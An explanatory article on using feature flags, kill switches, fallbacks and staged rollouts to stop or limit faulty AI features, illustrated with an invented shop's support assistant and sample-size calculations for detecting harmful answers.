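# Kill switches and feature flags for deployed AI features: what they can stop and where they fail

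## How feature flags and kill switches work in an AI product

A feature flag is a setting that a program checks while running to determine whether to use a certain piece of code, and for which users. A kill switch is a flag or similar control that a company keeps for turning a feature off quickly in an emergency. Web companies used both long before they had AI products. In an AI product, the company that builds the feature (the deployer) often rents the model from another company (the provider), and neither can foresee every answer the model will produce. When answers go wrong, flags let the deployer turn the feature off, narrow it, or return to an earlier version (a rollback) without shipping new code.

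Flickr's December 2009 blog post *Flipping Out* describes how the photo-sharing site put all its code, including features months from completion, on its live servers several times a day. A flag hid each unfinished feature, a "flipper" could turn it on for a single user, and launching the feature meant changing one "false" to "true". Flickr's redesigned homepage ran unseen on the live servers for ten days before launch, according to Kitchen Soap's *Convincing management that cooperation and collaboration was worth it* (2012).

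### One request, from message to stored answer

A hypothetical shop has an AI support assistant on its website. The assistant writes 100,000 new answers a day. The site also serves 30,000 cached answers a day, which are earlier answers stored for 24 hours and reused without running the model again. The assistant issues a refund in 5% of new conversations, or 5,000 refunds a day if each new answer counts as one conversation. It also writes summaries to customer records.

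When a customer writes that a parcel is late, the shop's app first checks the flag for the whole assistant. If the flag is off for this customer, the app uses a fallback, such as a fixed message, an older model or a human. The same check can limit the assistant to certain users, such as staff or people in one country. *Feature Flag*, a short article on Martin Fowler's software site, recommends checking a flag only at the entry points that lead users to a feature. This keeps the code tidy, but a single check can only turn the whole assistant on or off, and a shop might want to change its parts separately.

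Next the app assembles the prompt, the text it will send to the model. The prompt contains standing instructions, the conversation so far and the new message, and a flag can select the version of the instructions. The app then searches the shop's documents and order data for passages to add, a step called retrieval, and a flag can change which collection it searches. When the app calls the model, a flag can supply the model's name, so the shop can switch from a new version back to an old one.

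The model returns either text or a request to use a tool, a function in the shop's own software that looks up an order or pays a refund. The app, not the model, runs the tool, so a flag can turn off refunds and leave order lookups working. Filters then check the text before the customer sees it, and a flag can make them stricter for some users. Finally, the app stores the answer for reuse and writes the summary, and each of these steps can have its own flag.

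LaunchDarkly, a company that sells a flag service, lists prompts, models, knowledge bases and safety filters among the things its customers can change in a running AI feature. But the app calls the model provider directly, with its own credentials, rather than through LaunchDarkly, so a flag can change only what the app's code lets it change.

AWS's *Run an A/B test with configuration bundles* includes a sample support agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools) with tools for order lookups, returns and discounts. Before every model call, the agent reads its instructions from a "configuration bundle", a versioned set of settings stored outside the code. AWS says a bundle can also vary the model's name, but this program reads only the instructions from it. The model's name and the list of tools are fixed in the code. If the bundle contains no instructions, the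 program uses one generic sentence about being a helpful support assistant and keeps all three tools. A shop that copied the sample could change the agent's instructions at runtime, but it could not remove the discount tool without changing the code.

### How the program reads a flag

An app could ask a remote flag service about every request. Cloudflare's *Introducing Flagship* (2026), which announces the network company's own flag service, points out the cost: each user then waits for an extra network call. The common alternative is to copy the rules into the app. LaunchDarkly's software fetches them when the app starts, keeps them in memory, and receives later changes over an open connection. In simplified form:

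```
# when the app starts
rules = fetch_rules(flag_service)     # keep in memory; changes stream in

function read_flag(flag, user, default):
    if rules never arrived:
        return default
    for rule in rules[flag], in order of priority:
        if rule matches user and bucket(user.id, flag) <= 1000 * rule.percent:
            return rule.value
    return rules[flag].value_for_everyone_else

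# on each customer message
if read_flag("support-assistant", customer, default = OFF):
    answer = run_assistant(customer, message)
else:
    answer = fallback(message)
```

A flag's rule might match customers in one country, or members of staff. The program uses the default value when it cannot get a value from the flag service. OpenFeature's *Flag Evaluation API*, an open standard that several flag services follow, requires the programmer to supply a default with every flag check. The check must return that default on any error, so that a broken flag service does not crash the app.

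According to LaunchDarkly, copies of a program that are already running when an outage begins keep using the last rules they received, and only copies that start during the outage use the default. A busy site runs many copies at once and starts more as traffic rises, so one customer of the invented shop could reach the assistant while another, on a newer copy, gets the fallback.

The assistant may be off because somebody turned it off or because the program failed to get the rules, and an "off" value alone doesn't show which. OpenFeature therefore defines a more detailed check, which returns an error code and, where available, the reason for the value. Operators need this check to tell whether the switch worked.

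### How a percentage rollout picks its users

In a staged rollout, a company releases a change to a growing share of users, with checks between the steps. The first small share is called the canary group. The company should not choose users at random on every request, because a customer could then get the new model for one message and the old one for the next.

Flag services instead use a hash, a function that turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The method in LaunchDarkly's *Percentage rollouts* combines the user's identifier, the flag's name and some extra text particular to the flag, then hashes the result into one of 100,000 buckets. The `bucket` function in the code above does this. Each 1% of a rollout equals 1,000 buckets, so a rollout to 50% covers buckets 1 to 50,000. Raising it to 70% adds buckets 50,001 to 70,000, and everyone who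 already had the feature keeps it.

If a team cuts a feature's rollout from 25% of users to zero and later returns it to 25%, the same users get the feature again, according to *Stickiness*, a documentation page from Unleash, another flag service. So a shop that withdraws a faulty model and then tries a repaired one at the same percentage will try it on the same customers who got the faulty one. Unleash lets a team reshuffle users by changing one of the inputs to the hash that assigns them.

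Because the hash includes the flag's name, two flags select users independently. Suppose the shop tests a new model on 10% of customers and, under a separate flag, a new prompt on 10%. Only about 1% of customers get both, so a fault that occurs only when the two are combined will be hard to notice until both rollouts have grown.

Percentage rollouts depend on a stable identifier. For a visitor with neither a user ID nor a session ID, Unleash draws a random number. Cloudflare's *Percentage rollouts* gives a missing identifier as the probable cause when a user's results change between requests. Supplying the wrong kind of identifier can be worse. In an example from LaunchDarkly, a flag meant to turn a feature on for 50% of users turns it on for every request that identifies a device instead of a user. Those requests get the first option listed with a share above zero, which in this case is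 "Enabled".

### Four kinds of flag

Flags with different purposes look much the same in code but should be managed differently. In *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, an article on Fowler's site, Hodgson (2017) sorts flags by how long they last and how dynamic the toggling decision is. The last column applies the categories to the invented shop.

| Kind | Typical life | How the decision varies | In the shop |
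|---|---|---|---|
| Release flag | A week or two, sometimes longer | Usually fixed for a given release | Hides a half-built voice assistant |
| Experiment flag | Hours to weeks | By user, under fixed settings | Compares two prompts |
| Operational flag | Mostly short; a few stay almost indefinitely | Operators change it when trouble starts | Turns off refunds |
| Permission flag | Often years | By user | Offers the assistant to loyalty members only |

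Kill switches are long-lived operational flags in this scheme. In Hodgson's examples, a site under heavy load turns off a resource-intensive recommendations panel, or a retailer disables non-essential features just before a popular product goes on sale. Switching the feature off fully solves the problem in these cases, because the problem is the load the feature creates while it runs. But if an assistant has paid wrong refunds and put false summaries into customer records, turning it off prevents new errors without correcting the existing ones.

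A flag can also change category. Hodgson describes a recommendations panel that starts behind a release flag, moves to an experiment flag and ends behind an operational flag, with different people in charge along the way. He also advises teams to remove flags they no longer need, and release flags soonest. This is good practice, but if the assistant's release flag is its only off switch, a team that follows the advice will delete that switch two weeks after launch. Before then, someone has to reclassify the flag as operational and name an owner.

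### Turning off without redeploying, and going wrong without redeploying

To redeploy, a team builds a new version of the program, tests it and replaces the copies on its servers. Rolling back to last week's version also undoes every other fix made since. A runtime flag changes one behaviour in the version already running, and is usually faster.

Hodgson prefers to change flags by redeployment wherever their purpose allows it, because the change then goes through the same tests and version history as code. He makes an exception for operational flags. Editing a prompt at runtime can also do damage. In three incidents in 2025, users of the chatbot Grok on the social network X received a modified system prompt (the standing instructions). According to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, the official explanations were rogue employees in two cases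 and a bad update in the third.

An AI feature can also go wrong when its deployer has changed nothing. Someone may introduce an error into the returns policy, which retrieval then brings into the prompt. More awkwardly, the provider may change the model behind a name, and some names are aliases meant to be updated this way. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records new models behind the name "chat-latest" on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November, and recommends other models for production use. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that all nine providers it examined offered versioned names, but only two published a central list matching aliases to dated versions.

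Choosing a dated version removes that source of surprise, but the provider can still change the software that runs the model. In August 2025 such a change degraded some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours, until Anthropic rolled it back, according to a company notice that Willison quotes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. The model's name stayed the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* adds that the first complaints that month were hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback.

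How often this happens is less clear. Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt every hour for more than four months to 189 model endpoints (the addresses where apps reach a model) at ten providers. They tracked the probabilities each model assigned to the first word or word fragment of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year, at seven providers and none at OpenAI. No provider confirmed a specific change. The study is decent evidence that the system behind a fixed model name can change, but its method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or show whether answers got worse.

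*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023 "without any version change". This figure deserves less trust because it comes from a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that, as Chauvin and colleagues point out, compared explicitly different versions.

In the invented shop, a faulty model update makes 1 new answer in 500 harmful. That is 200 harmful answers a day, or about eight an hour, and roughly 470 over 56.5 hours. If the shop adopted the update by changing a flag to a new model name, it can change the flag back to the old one. If the provider made the change under the name the shop was already using, the change does not appear in the shop's own records and the shop has no earlier setting to restore. The shop can still select a different model, withdraw the refund tool or turn the assistant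 off.

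## Deciding what the switch controls and what replaces the feature

Each of these options stops a different part of the harm and has different drawbacks. A team should compare them before launch, because an engineer woken at night is badly placed to do so. In September 2026, Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health, an Indiana hospital group, and other health IT leaders explained why they design an AI tool's kill switch before the tool goes live, as Bruce reported in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (2026). *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a March 2026 white paper from Duke-Margolis, supports starting early on the grounds that existing patient-safety procedures do not always catch problems such as invented statements or a gradual loss of accuracy.

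### Scope

A switch can cover one tool, one group of users, one model version or the whole assistant. The tianpan.co engineering blog post *Your AI Feature Needs a Kill Switch That Isn't a Deploy* argues for narrow switches because faults rarely affect everyone equally. A damaged search index, for example, may spoil answers for only one business customer. The post recommends a separate flag and fallback for each important operation. In the invented shop, the refund tool, the chat answers and the summaries in customer records would each have their own flag and fallback.

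A narrow switch helps only when the team knows where the fault is. In the first minutes of an incident, the team may know only that customers are complaining, and then it needs a switch that turns off the whole assistant. The shop should have both kinds, but not dozens of switches, because staff must test every one and find the right one under pressure.

A team can also deny the AI access to a function from the start. UCHealth, a Colorado hospital group, has an immediate kill switch and strict permissions for its AI agents and gives them no access to ordering, according to a blog post from Awesome Capital (2026). Without that access, an agent can't order the wrong drug, so UCHealth doesn't need a switch to prevent that error.

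### Measures between on and off

Suppose again that a faulty model update makes 200 of the shop's 100,000 new answers harmful each day. The shop can take at least six measures, listed here roughly from least to most restrictive.

| Measure | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit that halves new answers | About 100 harmful answers a day | 50,000 requests a day wait or get the fallback |
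| Refund tool removed | All automatic refunds, right and wrong; harmful text continues | Staff or a web form must handle up to 5,000 refunds a day |
| Human approval for each refund | The wrong refunds that reviewers notice; harmful text continues | 5,000 reviews a day |
| Earlier model | Faults that came with the new model, but not faults in the documents or instructions | The new model's improvements; the old one may not fit today's tools |
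| Fixed reply | All new model answers | 100,000 requests a day get no specific help |
| Off, with the chat window hidden | All new model answers, and background work such as summaries if the switch covers it | Customers must find another way to reach the shop |

Customers would barely notice if a person had to approve each refund, but the reviews would be expensive. At two minutes each, they would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. WellSpan, another hospital group, does pay for review on this scale. Its AI phone assistant handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month, and a person reviews every one, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026). But no clinician takes part in the calls, so the reviewer seems to catch a mistake only after the patient has heard it. The shop's reviewers would have to check each refund before it was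 paid.

Turning off one part of a feature can easily leave most of the fault in place. If the harmful answers are spread evenly, only about 10 of the 200 occur in conversations with a refund, so removing the refund tool leaves at least 190 a day. Removing it may still be the right first step, because a wrong payment is harder to correct than a wrong answer. The shop could then also return to the earlier model.

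A second post on the tianpan.co blog, *The Kill Switch Nobody Wired Because the Feature Never Failed*, includes a switch position called "abstain", in which the feature stays visible but declines more requests. This keeps more of the feature working than giving everyone a fixed reply. But the system needs a way to identify doubtful answers, and when a model invents a returns policy, its output may contain no sign of uncertainty.

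### Where the graduated idea comes from

In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) list similar measures for companies that develop the most advanced models and let customers use them over the internet. They were concerned with catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen. The measures fall into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, limits on its capabilities, bans on certain uses, and shutdown. They intended developers to combine these measures. Their list draws heavily on an earlier one by Shevlane and colleagues.

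Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues feared that companies would hesitate longer to withdraw a model once doing so would break their customers' software. A partial restriction disrupts customers less, so a company may be readier to impose one as a precaution.

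A partial restriction can also leave the danger in place. In one hypothetical scenario, attackers get past a model's filters, and the developer considers keeping access open for a few trusted customers. It withdraws the model completely instead, because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) restates the list and adds little. The newer ideas come mostly from people who run AI features. The tianpan.co posts apply graduated measures to a single feature in a deployer's product, where an engineer can change one prompt or one tool. Hospitals also use the steps in the opposite direction, giving a tool more freedom as it performs well. At UCHealth, an agent can start in a "shadow-like mode" and be given more autonomy if it is accurate. If the hospital later has to return a tool to a lower setting, it already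 knows how the tool works there.

Researchers have also built graduated measures into software that supervises agents. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes MI9, a 2025 framework whose six components include "graduated containment". The paper itself deals with replacing one version of a component with another and reverting when the replacement fails.

### Whether the fallback still works

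Returning to last month's model may not be safe, even though it worked then. The shop has since changed its tools, documents and instructions, and the old model has never run with the new ones.

Qin and colleagues studied a similar problem on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. Their system runs four checks before a new version of a skill goes live. The interface check tests whether the rest of the software can still call the skill. The policy check tests whether the existing safety rules cover everything the skill can do. The behavioural check compares the skill's errors, retries and timing with expected values, and the recovery check tests whether the system could still stop safely or go back if the skill failed.

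They designed these checks for upgrades, but a rollback is also a change of version, and the shop can ask the same questions about it:

- **Interface:** The refund tool now requires a reason code. The old instructions never mention one, so every refund request fails.
- **Policy:** The old instructions promise refunds within 60 days, but the shop has since cut the period to 30.
- **Behaviour:** The shop's help documents have grown, and the old model overlooks rules near the end of a long passage.
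- **Recovery:** The provider may have retired the old model, or the old model may fail too, in which case the shop needs another fallback.

Recovery is easy to overlook. In an example from Qin and colleagues, an upgraded grasping skill succeeds more often but grips 40% harder and skips an alignment check. Every grip stays below the force limit, so the upgrade passes the ordinary safety rules. But the rollback procedure relied on the alignment check, so the upgrade has broken rollback, and nobody will find out until they need it.

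The researchers activated upgraded skills and then introduced faults such as noisy sensors and delayed movements. Rollback restored a safe working state in 79.6% of attempts. Without the recovery check the figure was 58.3%, although they calculated this from the logs of the full runs and did not repeat the experiment. Little can be inferred from either percentage about a shop's chatbot, but rollback failed about one time in five even in a system built around it.

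Their system distinguishes a hard rollback, which removes the new version from use immediately, from a soft demotion, which takes it out of live use but keeps it for testing. After a hard rollback in the shop, only the old model runs. After a soft demotion, the new model could still receive copies of customers' messages, but customers would see only the old model's answers. This helps engineers find the fault, but the shop pays to run two models and must make sure the new one cannot issue real refunds.

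Some fallbacks depend on the part that failed. *I Hardcoded the Kill Switch* (Romitelli, 2026) gives sample code for a recruitment assistant that plans several steps and falls back to an older, simpler procedure when the planning fails. Romitelli keeps the old procedure compatible with current prompts and document searches, which deals with much of the problem above. But both procedures call the same language model, so the fallback protects users from faults in the planning but not in the model.

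A fallback without a model avoids this. The tianpan.co posts suggest a keyword search, a fixed list of common questions or the original document in place of its summary. Human staff can do more, but they can't handle as many requests as the assistant. If the shop sent all 100,000 daily requests to people and each took five minutes, it would need more than 1,000 staff on eight-hour shifts. Even if nine in ten customers gave up or helped themselves, it would need about 100. The fixed reply therefore has to solve common problems, for example with a link to parcel tracking, so that staff can handle urgent cases.

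### When the program cannot read the flag

The team must also choose each flag's default value. This is similar to choosing whether a program should fail open when a component breaks, letting requests pass without it, or fail closed, blocking them.

Suppose the shop uses a small AI model to sort incoming emails by department. If the sorter breaks, the program should fail open by putting every email in a general queue. Staff will work more slowly, but blocking the emails would be worse.

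A filter that checks the assistant's answers for dangerous advice should fail closed. If the filter does not respond, the customer should get the fixed reply, because nobody can take back advice that a customer has already read. O'Brien and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that a filter should block pathogen designs without waiting for a person.

Failing open can also undo a shutdown of the whole assistant. If the shop has turned the assistant off because of a fault and the flag service then breaks, a default of "on" will bring the faulty assistant back in any copy of the app that starts during the outage. The shop could accept "on" for a harmless function such as order lookups, but refunds should default to "off".

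A flag's name can undo this planning. Romitelli's program treats only the word "true" as true and everything else as false. This is cautious for a flag named "enable refunds", because a typing error leaves refunds off. But if the flag is named "disable refunds", refunds will keep running when an engineer types "yes" in an emergency or when the value is missing.

### Who may turn it off, and who may turn it on again

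On Toyota's production line, any worker could pull the "andon cord" to pause production. O'Brien and colleagues offer this as a model for AI companies, and note that Amazon's customer-service agents can withdraw a product from sale after reports of defects. Whoever sees the problem should be able to stop it without first persuading a manager.

The post on unwired kill switches recommends written instructions that give the flag's exact name, what customers see at each setting and who may choose each setting. If the instructions don't say who may choose, an engineer may wait for somebody senior to wake up. They could let the engineer on call switch to a simpler model without approval but require a director's approval to turn the feature off.

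Whether that is sensible depends on the harm. In the shop, waiting an hour for the director means about eight more harmful answers, while switching the feature off unnecessarily for an hour sends about 4,200 requests to the fallback. Waiting is defensible if the harmful answers are merely rude, but not if they tell customers to use a recalled heater. For harm that serious, the engineer needs authority to use every setting.

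The team can also automate the response. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer's system suspends most users' access when more than 3% of answers are marked unsatisfactory. False alarms can interrupt service and teach staff to ignore warnings, so O'Brien and colleagues propose triggering mild measures on weak evidence and severe ones only on strong evidence. The shop could make its filters stricter automatically after a small rise in complaints and turn the assistant off only after a large one.

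Turning the feature on again should be harder than turning it off. The fault may still be there, and the people who want the feature back are often under commercial pressure. O'Brien and colleagues call for a separate approval process with extensive testing, ideally by outsiders. They also advise companies to write exceptions into contracts that guarantee a level of service, so that they are not obliged to restart a dangerous model to meet the guarantee. As an example of a slow restart, they cite AstraZeneca, which paused a Covid-19 vaccine trial after a participant fell ill and needed regulators in five countries to agree before it could continue. A shop can use a much simpler process, but someone other than the person who made the faulty change should approve the feature's return.

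Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals, advises them to decide in advance how staff will know that a tool is failing, who can stop it, which manual procedure takes over and what must happen before staff can use the tool again.

For every change, the shop should record who made it, when, the old and new values, and the reason. Qin and colleagues' system also records each version's origin, test results and activation decision, and whether the system later rolled it back. It is just as important to log the exact model version with every answer. A record of flag changes shows when a faulty model was on, but the shop will also need to know which customers had it during a staged rollout.

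### Limits that a flag cannot change

Anyone who can turn a feature off with a flag can usually turn it on again with the same flag. Romitelli decided that this was too easy. His recruitment assistant had begun to ask clarifying questions that slowed recruiters down, and he feared that a colleague would restore the behaviour while testing something else. He put a second condition in the code:

```
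code_allows = False    # changing this takes review and a new release
enabled = code_allows and (setting == "true")
```

The setting has no effect while the first line is "False". The program also will not start if someone tries to turn the behaviour on, so people will notice the attempt.

Rolling back code is slow. According to the tianpan.co post on avoiding deploys, a standard rollback takes 20 to 40 minutes from the first alert to recovery. It also may not fix the problem, because the provider may have changed the model while the shop's code stayed the same.

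Romitelli wants turning a feature on to be slow, and the post argues that turning it off should be fast. A program can do both if the code decides whether a feature may ever run and a flag can turn a permitted feature off at any moment. Romitelli's own version makes both changes slow. It reads its settings once, when the program starts, so even turning off a permitted feature means restarting every running copy.

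His rule for choosing between code and flags is also doubtful. He puts a limit in code when a failure would damage users' trust or block their work, and uses a flag when the failure is recoverable. But an unwanted question wastes a few seconds of a recruiter's time, and a flag seems enough for that. A better test is how bad the result could be if somebody turned the feature on by mistake. In the shop, the refund tool's code should block any refund larger than what the customer paid, however the flags are set.

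Such a limit can delay legitimate changes. During a product recall, the shop may want to refund return postage as well, and it will have to release new code or make the payments by hand. That delay is usually tolerable, because loosening a safety limit is seldom as urgent as stopping harm. The refusal to start is more disruptive, because one stray setting can keep the whole program down, including its harmless parts. Both sides argue from experience and imagined incidents, so it is still unknown how often people turn dangerous features back on by accident.

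### Keeping the emergency switch apart from the launch flag

Creating separate launch and emergency flags from the start is safer than reusing the launch flag as the emergency switch, because somebody would have to remember to reclassify the reused flag before the routine cleanup. The post on unwired kill switches describes a hypothetical team that approves an automated proposal to delete the launch flag for its AI summariser. Six weeks later, the provider updates the model, the summariser starts inventing clauses in legal documents, and the engineer on call has no quick way to stop it.

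Deleting the launch flag was correct because the team had finished deciding whether to release the feature. The emergency switch is needed for as long as the feature runs, since the feature could still fail after three months without problems. A cleanup program or a hurried reviewer may not tell the two flags apart, so teams can mark emergency switches as permanent or store them in a separate system.

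In the shop, "assistant-rollout" could hold the percentage of customers who have the new assistant, and "assistant-mode" could offer the settings "live", "earlier model", "fixed reply" and "off". The app should check the mode first, so that "off" applies to everyone whatever the rollout percentage. When the rollout reaches 100%, the team can delete "assistant-rollout" and keep "assistant-mode". Named settings also let an engineer choose "off" from a list instead of having to work out whether "true" on a flag called "disable" means that the assistant is running.

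## Releasing in stages, and how much harm a small release can reveal

Suppose the shop wants to give its assistant a new model, and the "assistant-rollout" flag sets the percentage of customers who get it. The team has to decide what percentage to start with, how long to wait before each increase, and which signs would make them stop. Most published advice comes from companies worried about crashes and slow pages, which show up within minutes. A chatbot's false statements are harder to spot, and a small release can run for weeks before anyone reports one.

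### From an unseen copy to full release

In the first stage, called shadow testing, the new model answers copies of customers' messages, but customers see only the old model's answers. Uber shadow-tests more than 75% of its critical online uses of machine learning, according to the company's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*. Microsoft describes a cheaper version, in which the old model answers every request and the new one gets copies of only 10%.

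The app must block the new model's refunds at this stage, as it would after a soft demotion. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in the company's guide to running large services, adds that copied traffic can distort measurements. If both versions share a cache, the new one can use data the old one has just stored, so it looks faster than it is.

Shadow testing can also miss chat failures that appear only after the new model has led a conversation for several turns. Customers reply to the old model's answers, so this never happens in the test.

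The release goes to the canary group next, and then to larger shares, with a wait after each increase. *Automating safe, hands-off deployments*, a 2020 article by the engineer Clare Liguori, explains how Amazon's cloud business, AWS, does this. AWS (2021) submitted the article to NIST, the US standards agency. AWS's *Using predefined deployment strategies* (2026) lists ready-made schedules for customers who keep flags in its AppConfig service. Apple's *Release a version update in phases* gives the App Store's schedule, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends a schedule for prompt changes.

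| Schedule | First step | After that |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, its own services | One server or container, with at most 10% of an area's requests, for at least an hour | At least 12 hours after the first region and 2–4 hours after each later group; all regions in four or five business days |
| AWS, customers' flags | 20% | Another 20% every six minutes, then 30 minutes of monitoring |
| Apple, app updates | 1% on the first day | 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% on the next six days |
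| *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, prompts | 5–10% | 24–48 hours of monitoring before any increase |

Apple's percentages apply to people with automatic updates, and anyone else can download the new version at once. A developer can pause the release for up to 30 days, but pausing doesn't return a phone to the old version. An AI feature inside a phone app therefore needs its own flag.

Meta moves even more slowly when it removes an input from the models that rank its advertisements. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes withdrawing an input by 1–2% a day in cautious rollouts. This avoided 50–55% of the performance loss that sudden removal caused, because the models keep learning from new data and can adjust. The shop's rented model does not learn from the shop's traffic, so slow steps give the shop time to notice a fault but do not make the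 fault less severe.

Amazon's teams also avoid starting releases at night and at weekends, and many avoid Fridays, because the engineer on call takes longer to respond. They can shorten the waits for an urgent fix if very senior engineers review it. It is harder to decide whether a command to switch a feature off should also go out in stages, since each stage prolongs the harm.

### Rules for stopping

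The team should write its stop rules before the release, before anyone has a result to defend. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends that clinical and research software go through a period of shadow testing, then a limited rollout with "predefined stopping criteria".

Amazon's deployment system monitors alarms for errors, delays and overloaded processors, and automatically reverses a release if one goes off. Some of these alarms cover only the canary servers, because a failure there can be hard to see in figures for the whole service. In Google's example, sending 5% of traffic to a version that fails on 20% of requests raises the overall error rate to only 1%, which may look like normal variation. Google also advises running one canary at a time and judging it on no more than about a dozen measures.

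None of those alarms would go off if the assistant invented a returns policy, because the answer would arrive on time and without an error code. Uber is therefore adding measures of policy compliance, relevance and invented content for its generative AI features. The shop could also track refunds. With 1,000 conversations a day in the canary group, about 50 refunds is normal, and more than 70 would be very unlikely by chance. For some faults, such as advice to keep using a recalled heater, a single case should be enough to trigger an alarm.

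The old and new versions should run side by side, because if the shop switched everyone on Monday and compared Monday with Sunday, it would mostly measure the difference between weekdays and weekends. But *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that when a company retrains a model because its data has changed, the data keeps changing during the comparison, and the same change may have corrupted the new model.

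### How many answers it takes

In the shop's example, a faulty model makes 1 new answer in 500 harmful, so the chance *p* that any one answer is harmful is 0.002. The chance that one answer is harmless is 1 − *p*. If answers are independent, the chance that *n* in a row are all harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which leaves:

```
chance of at least one harmful answer = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

At 1% exposure the new model writes 1,000 answers a day. If each answer has a 1 in 500 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 86% after one day and 95% after about 1,500 answers, or a day and a half. In general, if each answer has a small chance *p* of being harmful, it takes about 3/*p* answers to reach a 95% chance of at least one harmful answer.

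But the shop may not hear about the harmful answer. A customer who reads that the returns period is 60 days has no reason to complain until the shop refuses the return. If customers report only 1 harmful answer in 20, the chance that any one answer leads to a report falls to 0.0001. The shop then needs about 30,000 answers, or 30 days, for a 95% chance of at least one report.

| Share with the new model | Time until a harmful answer is 95% likely | Time until a report is 95% likely | Harmful answers a day |
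|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 days | 30 days | 2 |
| 10% | 3.6 hours | 3 days | 20 |
| 50% | 43 minutes | 14 hours | 100 |
| 100% | 22 minutes | 7 hours | 200 |

By the time a report is 95% likely, the model has given about 60 harmful answers, whichever row the shop chooses. A larger share reaches 30,000 answers sooner, but it also produces the harm sooner. A small share limits the further harm done while the team reacts. If the team takes a day to confirm the report and reverse the change, two more customers get a harmful answer at 1% exposure, compared with 200 more at full release.

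Releasing a model to a growing share of customers is a compromise. On Apple's schedule, the assistant would pass 30,000 answers during the fifth day, when 20% of customers would have the new model and each further day of delay would add 40 harmful answers.

AWS's recommended schedule for flags would finish in an hour. By then the new model would have written about 3,000 answers, around six of them harmful, with only about a one-in-four chance that anyone had reported one. An hour is long enough to find out whether a new setting crashes the app, but it hardly tests the assistant's honesty. Amazon's own teams also wait for a minimum number of requests, which is 100 in Liguori's example. A fault that affects 3% of requests will very probably appear at least once in 100, but the shop's fault would have only an 18% chance of appearing.

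The shop can shorten the 30 days by having staff read the answers. At two minutes each, 1,000 answers a day would keep about four people busy, and if they recognised every harmful answer, the day and a half would be enough. Reading all 100,000 daily answers would take more than 400 people, so the canary stage is probably the only time the shop can afford to read everything its new model writes to customers.

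### Telling a fault from the normal rate

So far the old model has been blameless. Suppose instead that it also gave a harmful answer once in 1,000, so the new model has doubled the rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. One harmful answer now proves nothing, and the shop has to compare two rates. A standard formula gives the number of answers it needs from each model:

```
n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²
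  = 7.85 × [0.002 × 0.998 + 0.001 × 0.999] / 0.001²
  ≈ 23,500
```

The 7.85 comes from two common choices, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't, counting differences in either direction. At 1% exposure, collecting 23,500 answers takes more than three weeks. If all the other customers serve as the comparison group, the canary needs only about 12,000 answers. Relying on reports from 1 customer in 20 instead of reading the answers raises the requirement to about 470,000 per group.

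Common events are much easier to compare. Detecting a doubling of the refund rate from 5% to 10% would take only about 430 conversations per group, less than half a day of the canary's traffic. That makes refunds worth watching, though a model can mislead customers without issuing a refund.

Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* also describes a limited role for small groups. At 1%, the company looks for obvious damage, such as a fivefold rise in crashes, and leaves subtle comparisons to later stages. By that standard, the shop's doubled rate is subtle, however serious each harmful answer may be.

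Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because they are correct only if every answer is independent. One customer may ask about the same late parcel six times and get the same false reply, so 1,000 answers to 300 customers contain less information than 1,000 answers to 1,000 customers.

### Looking before the test is over

A team running a three-week comparison will look at the results before it ends, and each look is another chance to mistake random variation for a problem. If the two models are equally good and the team applies an ordinary 5% test once, the risk of a false alarm is 5%. If it applies the test at ten evenly spaced points as the answers accumulate, the risk rises to about 19%, and at twenty points to about 25%. If it keeps testing with no fixed end, it will eventually get a false alarm.

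Sequential tests account for repeated looks at the data. In a simple one for the shop, a score starts at 1. Each harmful answer from the new model doubles the score, because such an answer is twice as likely at a rate of 0.2% as at 0.1%. Each harmless answer multiplies it by 0.998/0.999, which lowers it very slightly. The shop stops the release if the score reaches 20.

If the new model is as good as the old one, each answer multiplies the score by 1 on average (0.001 × 2 + 0.999 × 0.998/0.999 = 1), so the score's expected value stays at 1. Such a score has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the team can check it after every answer without exceeding a 5% risk of a false alarm. If 0.2% of answers are actually harmful, the score takes about 8,400 answers on average to reach 20. With a worse fault, such as 1 harmful answer in 50, the alarm could come after five harmful answers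 among the first 250, or about six hours.

This version requires the shop to know the normal rate in advance. An engineering post from Uber describes a method that compares two live groups instead. The system tracks crashes, frozen screens and completed steps, such as requesting a trip, for users with and without a new feature. For each measure, it calculates a range for the difference between the groups, made wide enough to stay valid under constant checking. The system withdraws the feature if the difference exceeds a set threshold, and treats the rollout as safe if the planned number of users arrives first. For one typical measure, ruling out a 3% deterioration with 90% confidence took about 18,000 users across both groups.

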